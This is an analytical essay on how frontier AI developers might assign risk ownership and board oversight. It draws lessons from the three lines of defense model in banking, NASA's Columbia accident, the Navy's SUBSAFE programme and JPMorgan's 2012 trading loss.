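# Risk ownership and board oversight at frontier AI developers

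## Who owns a risk and who oversees it

Risk governance is how an organisation decides who manages each of its risks, who checks that work, and what its board of directors sees and can stop. Banks and aircraft manufacturers have practised it for decades, partly because their regulators insist on it. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, came to it late. From 2023, several of them published safety frameworks, policies on how a developer assesses severe risks from its models and what it does at each level of risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares these policies with practice in older industries and notes that the companies mostly wrote them without building on, or even citing, the existing literature on risk management.

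Assigning ownership of a new model's risks is difficult mainly because the people who understand the model best are the ones developing it. Their employer judges their work by performance, schedule or revenue. If they also own the model's risks, the company relies on people who have reasons to judge those risks small. But anyone else given the responsibility will know less about the model and have fewer ways to act.

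### One risk inside one company

Suppose a developer is finishing a model that writes and debugs software very well. The same skill could help criminals find weaknesses in other people's computer systems and break in. Somebody has to be the risk owner, the named person who must keep this risk within the accepted level and answer for it if it exceeds that level.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes who would hold this responsibility at an AI company. It would start with a project's lead researcher at a mid-sized research lab, or with the product manager at a large technology company. It would then extend through middle management to an executive, typically the chief technology officer or the chief scientific officer. Schuett advised against dividing the responsibility between two executives because that can dilute it. In the invented company, the owner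 is therefore the chief scientific officer, who also runs the model's training.

The case for naming one person as the owner of a risk owes much to British banking. According to a summary by the FCA (2013), the UK's conduct regulator for finance, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' *Changing banking for good* (2013) found that senior bankers had worked with very little personal accountability. It also found that when things went wrong, they claimed ignorance or hid behind collective decisions.

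A risk owner also needs a limit to keep the risk under. Campos and colleagues give a fictional example for cyber risk. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, the company must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) at level 3 of a published scale of security against theft, so that the yearly risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million stays below 1%. The benchmark score is a key risk indicator, a measurable proxy for the danger, and the security level is a key control indicator, a measurable proxy for the strength of the safeguards. Campos and colleagues concede in a footnote that current methods make it hard to establish such links between a score and a probability of harm, so the example is more precise than any developer could justify.

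Campos and colleagues would have regulators choose the 1% limit, as in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. When they wrote, in early 2025, no regulator had set such a limit for AI, and no developer had explicitly set one for itself. In the invented company, the board of directors sets it instead.

Schuett assigns the next step, estimating risk, to the side of the company that builds the models, with help from specialists outside the team. This choice is delicate because testers who make only a modest effort to get a model to hack will report a low score, and a low score triggers no safeguards. Campos and colleagues therefore ask that testers try as hard as real attackers would, and that independent outsiders vet the test procedures and run their own evaluations.

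The chief risk officer heads the staff that monitor and challenge risk owners, and should not also run the business that creates the risk. A good one would ask the chief scientific officer whether the testers gave the model the tools that a criminal gang would have. They could also ask why the plan deals mainly with theft of the weights when most criminals could subscribe to the product.

Internal auditors check all of this afterwards or at intervals. They are a unit within the company that tests whether controls work and reports to the board, not to management. They would look for evidence that the level 3 security described in the policy is in place in the server rooms, and that the chief risk officer's staff asked their questions. Evidence of this kind, from someone other than the risk owner, is called assurance.

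Directors are told about the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and others' opinions of it. Board oversight consists of setting limits, receiving information about risk, and questioning or reversing management's decisions. It can include deciding whether to deploy a model, inside or outside the company, or hold it back. Directors have strong powers, including the power to replace the chief executive, but limited information. Most outside directors work part-time and, as Schuett points out, depend heavily on what the executives choose to tell them.

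Specialists look closely at reporting lines because these determine who appoints, assesses, pays and can dismiss a person, and to whom that person brings bad news. A chief risk officer whose bonus depends on the chief scientific officer has little real power despite the title.

### The three lines

Large companies commonly divide these roles into three lines. The first line takes risks and manages them, and includes the chief scientific officer and the research teams. The second line, headed by the chief risk officer, monitors and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two, and the board oversees all three.

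Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), in *Three Lines of Defence*, call the scheme's origins opaque, and Schuett mentions theories that trace it to the military, sport and quality control. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervisors, suggested something similar in 1999, and the first explicit mentions probably date from 2003. The scheme spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model reported that their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88%, and 96% among financial institutions. Internal auditors have a stake in the answer because the model gives them a line of their own.

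The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) published the best-known version of the three lines of defense model in 2013. Its revision (IIA, 2020) dropped "of defense" from the name and is clearer than many summaries about the limits of the second line's independence. Second-line risk officers support management and take part in its decisions, so the IIA considers them "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. The chief risk officer may report directly to the board, as some financial regulators require, but this provides only a degree of independence. Internal audit has more independence because the board hires and fires its head, approves its plan and budget, and meets its head without management present. The IIA also lets a company combine the first two lines, even in one person, which is a large concession for anyone worried about builders supervising themselves.

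Schuett's sample organisation chart applies the three lines model to an AI company. The chief risk officer reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, and the head of internal audit reports to the board's audit committee. Lawyers are in the second line if they only advise and in the first if they make decisions. He would generally keep technical safety, ethics and policy teams out of the second line, because they rarely see risk management as their job.

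As far as Schuett could tell from public documents, neither the big technology companies nor the mid-sized labs had adopted the three lines of defense model. The big companies had internal auditors, who paid little attention to AI's effects on society, while the labs usually had no internal audit team. He also wrote that the labs lacked a risk management team, but the journal version of his article (Schuett, 2023) added one exception, the Preparedness team that OpenAI had just set up.

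Schuett argues for adopting the model on practical grounds. When nobody coordinates responsibilities, gaps appear. In the invented company, the security team might assume that the safety team is watching for criminal customers, while the safety team assumes that the security team is. Writing down who has which role exposes such gaps, and auditors may find any that remain. They may also find controls that look good on paper but fail in practice, which Schuett considers one of the best reasons to have auditors. The board also gains an ally inside the company who does not work for the executives. Schuett acknowledges that these arguments rest on plausibility, not data.

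The record in banking is less encouraging. *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) describes how the lines of defence have failed, and takes most of its examples from two banks. At UBS, a Swiss bank that nearly collapsed in the American mortgage crisis, the investment bank built up a large position in securities tied to US home loans. Managers had tied pay to financial results more than to control, and information about the growing position lost detail in general reports before it reached the top. UBS's internal auditors examined the trading desk and found weaknesses, but they took months to finalise their report, which came too late to be of much use.

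Société Générale's failure in 2008 was in its second line. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank, held unauthorised speculative positions for more than a year. Staff in the back office and in risk control noticed irregularities and opened several inquiries, but Kerviel gave false answers and nobody pressed him hard enough. Arndorfer and Minto connect this with skill and standing, because people in the first line earn considerably more and have more experience than those who are meant to challenge them. They also describe how risk officers who deal with risk-takers every day gradually adopt their views, even where the organisation chart shows that the officers report to the board.

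*The practice of risk oversight since the global financial crisis* (Zhivitskaya, 2015) draws on 61 interviews and 17 weeks spent inside large financial institutions in London. One problem Schuett takes from this thesis is that second-line staff may not realise they see only what the first line decides to show them. This would apply fairly strongly at an AI developer, where the builders have the model, the test results and most of the people able to interpret them. Davies and Zhivitskaya also worry that several layers of control create a false sense of security: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is".

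Arndorfer and Minto propose adding a fourth line of defence, made up of outside auditors and bank supervisors. Davies and Zhivitskaya report little interest among firms or regulators in changing the structure. The proposal has a further drawback for AI because it assumes there is a supervisor with the staff and powers of a banking regulator.

Schuett looked for high-quality studies of whether the three-line model reduces risk and found none. The closest evidence is research on internal audit alone. In one survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, but the sample was small and the survey measured perceptions. A study of Denmark's 500 largest companies associated first- and second-line practices with better financial performance, which is not the same as safety. Researchers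 cannot randomly assign companies to governance structures, and companies apply the model so differently that they are hard to compare.

Schuett concludes that AI companies should ask how to implement the three lines of defense model well, not whether it works in general. This is reasonable advice for a company but disappointing for outsiders, who learn little from hearing that a developer has three lines unless they also know who is in them, what those people are paid for, and whom they can overrule.

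### Six parts of governance, and a register

Campos and colleagues divide governance into six parts: decision-making, advice and challenge, culture, oversight, audit and transparency. Most of them are at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management.

Senior managers each own specific risks and make the decisions. They should follow go/no-go rules that the company has set in advance, with a senior committee for decisions about risk and a quick way to escalate when the level of risk changes. A separate executive, the chief risk officer, is accountable for the risk management process and advises the risk owners, but does not own risks or make the decisions. The paper is stricter here than the IIA, which tolerates mixed roles. Its concern is that without an independent adviser, deadlines and performance targets will take priority over managing risk.

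Culture is a separate part because many of the people who notice a danger work several levels below the managers who decide what to do about it. If each level prefers to pass on good news, leadership receives only a small fraction of the relevant information and underestimates the risk, even though no one intended this. The recommended remedies are channels for anonymous reports and leaders whose own conduct shows that speaking up is safe. The board provides oversight, usually through an audit or risk committee. Audits involve both internal auditors and outside specialists, who can bring technical knowledge that internal teams lack. For transparency, a company would tell the public what risks its products pose to society and how it governs them, and would report incidents to industry bodies or regulators.

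A risk register brings this information together in a continuously updated list of every risk the company has identified. All employees can look up who is responsible for a risk and its current status. The table uses the fields that Campos and colleagues suggest, filled in with invented entries for the cyberattack risk.

| Field | Entry for the invented company |
|---|---|
| Risk owner | Chief scientific officer |
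| Risk level | 3% a year before safeguards; 0.8% a year after them (the residual risk) |
| Key risk indicator | 64% on a benchmark of hacking tasks |
| Mitigations and key control indicator | Security against theft of the weights: level 3, confirmed by an outside assessor |
| Link between the two | From 60% on the benchmark, level 3 is compulsory; expected residual risk below 1% a year |
| Action plan | Repeat the tests after every major update; head of security to restrict staff access to the weights by March |

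A register like this makes some ways of avoiding responsibility harder. Everyone can see when a risk has no owner, and a later investigator can see what the owner knew and when. But the register cannot ensure that the 0.8% estimate is accurate, and in most companies that estimate would come from the owner's own staff.

The framework requires the company to pause development if safeguards fall short, until they reach the required level, but it is less clear about who gives that order. The go/no-go rules bind senior managers, who are also the risk owners, so the decision to stop would ordinarily fall to someone who wanted the work to go ahead. The board can step in, but Campos and colleagues do not spell out a veto for the chief risk officer. Their main protection against commercial pressure is to have the company do most of the risk work before the final training run, when there is still no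 finished product or launch date.

### Why builders own risks, and what that costs

Arndorfer and Minto explain why banks make business staff the owners of risk. These staff handle transactions every day and know where the process is weak, so they can catch a problem early, tell the right manager at once and put in a remedy, whereas an auditor comes by only periodically. The same reasoning applies to AI developers. The research lead knows which data went into the model and can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off, while a risk officer can only advise. There is also a moral argument for making builders own the risk, since people who can hand a danger to another department have less reason to avoid creating it.

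Risk ownership also brings a conflict of interest. Arndorfer and Minto describe it in terms of pay and admit that they do not know how a bank should reward a trader who meets every control objective but brings in no revenue. An AI developer faces the same question about how to reward a research lead whose careful testing lets a competitor launch first.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap can be. A model is ready for release. Delaying it to finish one more safeguard would cost 10 units and remove a 2% chance of a serious accident. In an accident, the risk owner would lose 20 (a bonus, perhaps a job), the company 100, and society 1,000, which includes the other two losses. The expected loss is the probability of an accident times the loss. Delay is worthwhile when the expected loss is greater than 10, and the last column gives the probability above which that is true.

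| Who bears the loss | Loss in an accident | Expected loss at 2% | Delay pays above a probability of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk owner | 20 | 0.4 | 50% |
| Company | 100 | 2 | 10% |
| Society | 1,000 | 20 | 1% |

The owner and the company both launch, because their losses of 0.4 and 2 are less than 10. Only society gains from the delay, because its loss of 20 is greater than 10. No one in the example is reckless or misinformed, and each has correctly calculated the losses that fall on them.

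This assumes that all three feel the full 10 units of delay. An owner whose pay did not depend on the launch date might feel little of it, and would prefer to wait if their share were below 0.4. For a similar reason, Arndorfer and Minto propose keeping bonuses small and paying none until the employee has met a compulsory control objective.

If the company instead moves the decision up to its board, and the directors count only the company's money, they reach the same answer as the owner, because 2 is still less than 10. Such a board would change the decision when the probability of an accident is between 10% and 50%, where the owner would launch but the company would prefer not to. It would make no difference below 10%, the range that includes rare, very large accidents. At 2%, the board helps only if it is responsible for more than profit.

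One option is to raise the company's own loss from 100 to above 500 through fines or liability, since 2% of 500 is 10. The other is for directors to give weight to harm that falls on outsiders. Of society's 1,000 units of loss, 900 fall outside the company, and directors would have to count each of those as at least four-ninths of a unit of their own: 0.02 × (100 + 4/9 × 900) = 10. They would also have to be free to act on that concern, which a board whose duties run only to shareholders may not be.

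Even a board that cares only about public welfare can make the wrong decision, because it relies on others for the 2% estimate. If the risk owner's team puts the probability at 0.5% instead, society's calculated expected loss falls to 5 and launching looks right to everybody. The estimate could be too low without anyone lying, either because testers failed to bring out enough of what the model can do or because a summary lost its caveats on the way to the board, as the reports at UBS did. The directors have no second estimate to compare with the owner's unless a risk officer or an auditor has had the access, skill and time to produce one.

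## Who may waive a safety requirement at NASA and in the US Navy

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the space shuttle Columbia during launch. NASA engineers wanted photographs of the wing to judge the damage and give their managers a second estimate of the risk. They needed permission from managers who also ran the launch schedule, and those managers cancelled the request. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

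The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blames NASA's organisation as much as the foam strike. The journalist Graham Warwick reported that Hal Gehman, the board's chair, called the organisational cause "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances". The investigators compared NASA with the US Navy's submarine programme, where the people who could waive a safety requirement did not manage the schedule.

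### One programme with every power

NASA's Space Shuttle Program was the builder in this case, and its managers were responsible for the budget, the launch dates and safety. They also set the technical requirements and decided when to waive them, which meant letting the shuttle fly even though some part of it did not meet them.

The shuttle programme often waived safety requirements. It tracked 5,396 hazards on a Critical Items List. In 4,222 cases, failure of the component would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of these, about three in four, had a waiver. The programme granted a waiver when it could not redesign or replace a component, which can be reasonable because some parts of a spacecraft have no possible backup. But each flight relied on over 1,100 waivers, more than 36% of the total, that had not been reviewed in ten years. A committee had warned in 1988 that NASA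 lacked consistent criteria for granting waivers, and that the arguments for them were slanted towards showing that a design was safe.

Each NASA space centre had a safety organisation, but programmes "bought" its services, so a programme's budget helped determine how much checking it received. The shuttle's programme manager had a safety staff of one. At Johnson Space Center in Houston, a single official represented the centre, the programme and NASA headquarters at critical points in the safety process, and before launches he had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. These people would look like a second line on an organisation chart, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in meetings they could either approve the programme's analyses or argue against people who almost always had more information.

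The Rogers Commission, which investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, asked for a safety office at NASA headquarters with its own workforce and direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA opened the office but did not give it that authority. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the safety offices at NASA's centres still drew most of their money from the activities they were checking. NASA did not change the funding. In 2002 a task force noted that no independent safety body could halt a mission. It proposed a three-key launch process in which NASA, the main contractor and an independent safety body could each stop a launch.

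### Sixteen days in orbit

The shuttle programme had a basic requirement that no debris hit the vehicle. Foam had hit it on many flights, and managers had come to regard the damage as a maintenance problem. Two flights before Columbia's, foam from the same area of the fuel tank had dented a box on one of the booster rockets. The review before the next flight accepted the argument that nothing had changed and that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights.

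The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the part of the report that reconstructs the flight, shows that because of that decision, anyone who later called foam dangerous would be contradicting the programme's most rigorous review, in which many of the same people had taken part.

On 17 January, the day after launch, engineers reviewing the launch film saw a large object hit Columbia's left wing. No camera had a clear view of the impact, so Bob Page, who chaired the group, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center, about getting photographs of the wing in orbit, the first of three such requests. The military had the equipment to take them. That afternoon, before any analysis had started, senior managers said they believed the strike posed no safety problem and that work on it could wait until after the holiday weekend.

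Engineers at Boeing worked through the weekend anyway, using Crater, a formula that predicts how deep debris will dig into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Tests had validated Crater for pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and the engineers estimated this piece at about 1,200, or 400 times as large. The analyst who ran it had used it only twice before. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry.

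The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overestimated damage in small-scale tests and ignored a tougher layer at the bottom of each tile. A similar formula for the carbon panels on the front edge of the wing predicted that debris would penetrate at angles above 15 degrees, and in one scenario the foam struck at 21 degrees. The engineers discounted this as well, because the formula came from tests with ice, which is denser than foam. Both adjustments made the damage look smaller, and nobody had tested either for an object of this size.

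On 21 January the engineers, now organised as the Debris Assessment Team, agreed that they needed pictures. By then a manager at United Space Alliance, the main contractor, had heard the same concern from his employees on the team. He phoned Lambert Austin, who headed shuttle systems integration at Johnson, and Austin asked the Defense Department what it would take to get them. The third request came from Rodney Rocha, the team's NASA co-chair, who emailed an engineering manager to ask whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help. Rocha went through his own department instead of the mission's chain of command, partly because the mission's managers were not taking part in the team's work. The managers later treated his request as something the engineers wanted but the flight did not need.

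Hale also called the military on the morning of 22 January, and officers began to look for suitable equipment. Austin then told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team that ran the flight, about the request. Ham asked several senior colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and none of them did. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. At 8:30, within 90 minutes of the request, NASA's liaison officer cancelled it.

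Ham later said publicly that she had not known the team wanted the pictures. She had also worried that turning the shuttle to take them would interrupt its experiments, and according to notes from the time, she said NASA could do nothing about any damage it saw. Managers had not studied whether that was true. They also could not judge how useful the pictures would be, because nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's equipment could show.

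Schedule pressure affected what Ham was looking for. She was due to help manage the next shuttle mission, and a serious unsolved foam problem would delay it. That could also delay a section of the International Space Station that NASA had promised to launch by 19 February 2004. During Columbia's flight she reread the argument that had allowed shuttles to keep flying after the earlier foam strike and told her boss by email that it "was lousy then and still is". She saw that the argument was weak, but she was mainly interested in whether it would hold up for the next launch.

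Two senior safety officials also heard about the pictures on 22 January. Mike Card, a safety manager at headquarters, raised the matter with a colleague at Johnson and with Bryan O'Connor, NASA's highest-ranking safety official. O'Connor said he would defer to the shuttle's managers. He did not work for the programme, so the programme's control over safety budgets does not fully explain his answer. His office was responsible for policy and advice, while the programme made the decisions.

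On 24 January the Debris Assessment Team presented its findings. The engineers stressed that they did not know exactly where the foam had hit and that they had used Crater far outside its tested range. An hour later, a manager summarised the findings aloud for Ham's team without the charts, though he mentioned "a lot of uncertainty". When Ham asked whether the damage would only mean replacing tiles after landing, he agreed. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes omitted the foam strike.

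The engineers had concluded that their analysis did not show a danger to the flight. Rocha accepted the last part of the analysis on 26 January and told his managers that he saw no threat to the landing. This complicates any account in which managers ignored engineers who knew the truth. Most of the engineers still wanted photographs, because they knew how little their analysis could rule out. When the military offered pictures again on 29 January, a senior official accepted only on a "not-to-interfere" basis, and nobody took any.

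### Who has to prove what

After the cancellation, the Debris Assessment Team learned that managers would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked what that meant, most of the team shrugged. The engineers could not get pictures without first showing that the damage was serious, which they needed the pictures to do. Rocha wrote an email describing the refusal as "bordering on irresponsible" and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it. He said afterwards that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

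The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that managers had required the engineers to prove the shuttle unsafe, when normally somebody has to prove it safe. This reversal matters most when the evidence is poor. Rocha had warned that without better images the team's answers might range from "acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible". Such a wide range is a reason to find out more if the person who wants to carry on must prove safety, but it favours carrying on if the person who objects must prove danger. In that case, a manager can even weaken an objection by refusing to obtain the evidence.

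NASA had already made this mistake in 1986, when it required a contractor to prove that launching Challenger was unsafe, according to the Rogers Commission.

The shuttle Columbia had to come down eventually, and engineers wanted a few photographs first, which would have taken some time away from experiments. They were asking for much less than proof that the shuttle was completely safe. A strict duty to provide such proof can seem unreasonable, since nobody can do so for any spacecraft. An AI developer faces a similar choice when its testers suspect they have not found everything a model can do and ask for two more weeks. If the testers must first show that the model is dangerous, they will usually lose the argument.

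### An authority over requirements

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's main recommendation on organisation was to create a technical authority, an engineering body that would set safety requirements and have the sole power to waive them. It would have no responsibility for cost or schedule, and NASA headquarters would fund it directly. It would analyse hazards across the whole shuttle, independently verify that each launch was ready, and decide what counted as an anomaly.

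This last power matters because managers had spent much of Columbia's flight treating the foam strike as something familiar. Contractors had first classified it as "out-of-family", NASA's term for an event beyond previous experience. On 20 January, an entry in the engineering support log compared the debris to the piece from two flights earlier, and two days later the safety official at Johnson told Card that he had heard the strike was "in-family". A technical authority would have made that classification itself, and its engineers would not have been responsible for meeting a launch date.

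A separate recommendation would give the headquarters safety office direct command of the shuttle's safety staff and its own funding. The investigators evidently did not think this would be enough. They admired Naval Reactors, which runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion and had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. There, the engineers who own the technical requirements are responsible for safety, not just a separate office that watches them. Unlike a chief risk officer, who can only advise and challenge, a technical authority can withhold permission.

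NASA's response is harder to assess. According to the website btw.media, the agency "created independent engineering capacity", and an independent task group judged that it had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight. The quoted phrase could describe either a body that controls waivers or one that only advises. The difference matters because, after Challenger, NASA created the office the Rogers Commission wanted but did not give it the intended authority. When the shuttle Discovery flew in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off another part of the tank, a technical problem that better organisation alone could not fix, and NASA paused flights again for a redesign.

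### How the Navy divided the same powers

On 10 April 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy never established the exact cause. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), given to a committee of Congress after the Columbia accident, describes the most likely sequence: a pipe joint failed, the engine room flooded, salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down. Ice probably blocked the system that should have blown water out of the ballast tanks to bring the submarine up.

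Thresher had about 3,000 joints of the suspect type. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors used a new ultrasonic test on 145 of them, as many as they could test without delaying the vessel. They found 14% substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints on the whole submarine. The Navy had allowed a safety check only if it did not interfere with other work, as NASA did with Columbia's photographs forty years later.

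The Navy limited how deep its submarines could dive and within two months created SUBSAFE, a programme to keep water out of submarines and make sure a flooded one can get back to the surface. Sullivan, who was then the Navy's final authority on SUBSAFE's technical requirements, describes three separate roles.

- A programme manager runs the building or repair of submarines, answers for cost and schedule, and must make sure that the work complies with SUBSAFE.
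- The technical authority consists of engineers with a formal warrant for a particular subject, such as one type of system. They set the standards, and if something falls short, they identify the risk and decide whether to approve a waiver.
- The safety and quality assurance office manages SUBSAFE and audits everyone who works on it, including contractors and the Navy's own headquarters.

As a result, a manager may choose only among options the engineers have accepted. Suppose a valve arrives late and without the required test records, and the manager wants to install it so the submarine can sail on time. The engineers might refuse, accept it if the submarine stays in shallow water until somebody has tested the valve, or accept a different valve that already has its records. The manager, not the engineers, then decides which accepted option is worth the cost and delay, but cannot choose a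 rejected option to save time.

SUBSAFE also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to sail. A shipyard must show that a weld is good, even if nobody has found a fault in it. Each piece of work needs a record showing that it met the requirements, signed by the person who did it. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy cannot certify a submarine without these records, however skilled the workers and however good their work.

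Before a new submarine starts its sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior officer, with representatives of the other two roles in the room. Any of them can stop the certification until the problem is resolved, much as a committee of OpenAI's board can stop a release. The officer must also confirm that everyone agrees and discuss any dissent. Ham's meeting on 24 January had no equivalent step, and such a step might have brought out dissent like that in Rocha's unsent email.

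The separation is not complete, because the safety office and the technical representative at these meetings both belong to the Navy's directorate for undersea warfare, whose head certifies submarines after major repairs. Sullivan calls the roles organisationally independent, but they come under one commander fairly low in the hierarchy. Unlike NASA's safety staff, the Navy's safety office and technical representative have authority that the programme manager does not control. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found SUBSAFE relatively immune to budget pressure.

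### What the loss record can prove

According to Sullivan, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years. From the start of SUBSAFE to his testimony in October 2003, it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 people aboard. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE certified, so the Navy had lost no certified submarine by the time he testified. Sullivan also says the evidence points to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have prevented.

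Luck is a poor explanation for this improvement. If losses had continued at random at the old average rate, the Navy would have expected about 13 in those 40 years, and the chance of one or none would have been about 1 in 43,000. But the old rate might not have continued even without SUBSAFE, because much else changed. For example, nuclear submarines replaced the older types that had made up the fleet for most of the earlier period. The table shows how the result depends on the loss rate assumed without SUBSAFE. The rates in the last two rows are invented.

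| Losses without SUBSAFE | Expected in 40 years | Chance of one or none |
|---|---|---|
| One every 3 years | 13.3 | 1 in 43,000 |
| One every 10 years | 4 | 9% |
| One every 20 years | 2 | 41% |

If better designs and training alone would have cut losses to one every 20 years, the actual record would be unremarkable. The comparison also includes losses from every cause, but SUBSAFE covers only flooding and recovery.

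It is even harder to attribute the record to the division of roles. The Navy set up the separate safety and quality assurance office only in September 1985, so the structure that Sullivan described did not exist in full for more than half of the 40 years. SUBSAFE already had its requirements, certification and audits during that time, and any of these may have contributed more to the record.

A clean record also reveals little about whether a programme is healthy. The Navy ordered a review of SUBSAFE in 1984. Audits turned up discrepancies, components failed, and a group of senior engineers found that past success had encouraged complacency. People had begun to treat standards as goals. None of this showed in the loss record, because no certified submarine had sunk. NASA flew 87 shuttle missions between its return to flight after Challenger and the loss of Columbia, and its managers took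 those successes as evidence that foam was harmless.

The best evidence for SUBSAFE is therefore that the Navy caught this decline before it lost another submarine. That evidence is also fairly weak, because it comes from an officer who helped to run the programme. The investigators also cite the Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded research centre that verifies Air Force rockets before launch and faces no pressure over schedule or cost. They put the failure rate at 2.9% for launches with its involvement and 14.6% for commercial launches. These figures also support independent safety checks, but the two groups may also have used different rockets and spent different amounts on quality.

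### Is a submarine too easy a case?

Critics could fairly object that SUBSAFE works because its job is narrow and its technology changes slowly. Its purpose is to keep water out and bring the submarine back up. Other programmes deal with fires, weapons and reactors, and Sullivan says that completing the mission is not SUBSAFE's concern. Engineers also know what a sound pipe joint looks like and can test one. An AI developer, however, may train a model with abilities that nobody predicted. It also has no reliable way to turn test scores into a probability of harm, so a technical authority there would have little to enforce without good standards.

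The technology was less settled when SUBSAFE began than this objection suggests. Thresher was the first of its class and the most advanced submarine in the American fleet. The Navy wrote its first criteria within a year of the sinking, without knowing exactly what had caused it, and changed them 37 times over the next 11 years before collecting them in a manual in 1974. The programme itself produced some of the stability that outsiders now see, and it has since accommodated large changes, such as computerised steering on the newest submarines. After the sinking, the Navy also kept its submarines in shallower water, which sacrificed some capability but did not require a full explanation of the accident. An AI developer can similarly limit a new model to a few users, or withhold some of its tools, until the evidence improves.

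The narrow purpose was also a choice, and a developer could make a similar one by giving a technical authority power over only a few requirements, where a failure would be very serious and an inspector can check the facts. Examples are that protection against theft of the model's weights is in place, and that testers finished the planned tests with full access to the model. An inspector can check both without solving the whole problem of AI safety. For a requirement such as "the model will not help with a serious cyberattack", the objection still mostly holds, because the authority would be judging on thin evidence, just as the builders would. It is still worth giving that judgement to someone who loses nothing if the launch is delayed.

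This arrangement needs a good supply of engineers. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy had hired more than 1,000 to renew its workforce, for a net gain of only 300, and that he remained worried about having enough to support and oversee submarine work. At an AI developer, the people able to challenge a research lead are often the ones the lead most wants to hire. A technical authority would need its own specialists and enough computing power to repeat important tests. Otherwise it would have to rely on the programme's analysis, like NASA's safety staff.

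A company's technical authority would also need money that the builders do not control. NASA headquarters could have provided this, as the General Accounting Office's criticism had implied in 1990. In a company, the builders bring in the revenue that pays for everyone, so the protection has to come from above them. The directors could set the technical authority's budget, choose its leader, and require their own approval before anyone removes that person. Naval Reactors goes further and gives its director a term of at least eight years.

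## How JPMorgan's risk function failed to stop the 2012 trading loss

JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, had separated risk control from trading, unlike NASA, whose shuttle managers controlled both the safety requirements and the schedule. On paper, the bank had all three lines of defense. Its traders had written limits, a chief risk officer headed the staff who monitored them, a specialist group checked risk models, and internal auditors checked the rest. In 2012 the bank still lost about $6.2 billion on a single portfolio, after months of internal notices that the unit holding it was over its limits.

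The bank's Management Task Force and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations both investigated the loss at length. The task force published its report in January 2013, and the subcommittee published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* that March. The reports agree on most of the events but less on what to blame for the loss.

### A hedge that tripled in size

The Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested about $350 billion in deposits that the bank had not lent out. The trade publication Financial Advisor described the office's job as managing this excess cash while minimising risk. Ina Drew ran the office and reported to Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive and chairman.

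Traders in CIO's London office also ran the Synthetic Credit Portfolio. It held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. The portfolio was originally intended as a hedge that would make up some of the bank's loan losses in a recession.

At the end of 2011, management wanted CIO to reduce the capital that the portfolio tied up. Selling part of the portfolio would have lost around $500 million, by one internal estimate, so the traders instead tried to offset their old bets by adding opposite ones. The portfolio's net size, measured by the face value of the contracts, grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012. By then CIO held so much that it could not sell quickly without moving prices against itself. Other traders nicknamed Bruno Iksil, who placed the trades, the London Whale.

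### Risk officers inside the business

CIO's own risk officers belonged to the bank-wide risk organisation, but in practice they deferred to the people they were supposed to challenge. The task force found that at least some of them did not consider themselves independent enough of the business, and did not feel able to ask hard questions, criticise trading strategies or raise concerns with the bank's central risk managers.

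CIO had too few risk staff, and some lacked the necessary skills. Irvin Goldman became its chief risk officer early in 2012, while the traders were building the position. He had previously worked for Drew on strategy and had little experience of risk management. Arndorfer and Minto link Société Générale's failure to a similar gap between traders and risk staff. Outsiders might have questioned the strategy at CIO's risk committee, but it met infrequently and nobody from outside CIO regularly attended.

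The finance staff had a similar problem. John Wilmot, the unit's finance chief, had only a "dotted line" to the bank's chief financial officer, according to the magazine CFO. A dotted line is a secondary reporting line, and staff usually follow the main one when the two conflict. This mattered because CIO's finance staff included the group that checked whether the traders had valued their positions correctly.

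### More than 330 breaches

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office had five main kinds of limit or warning level, on measures ranging from its potential loss on an ordinary bad day to its potential loss in a crisis. According to the Senate subcommittee, the office exceeded them six times in the second half of 2011, about 170 times in the first quarter of 2012, and about 160 times in April alone.

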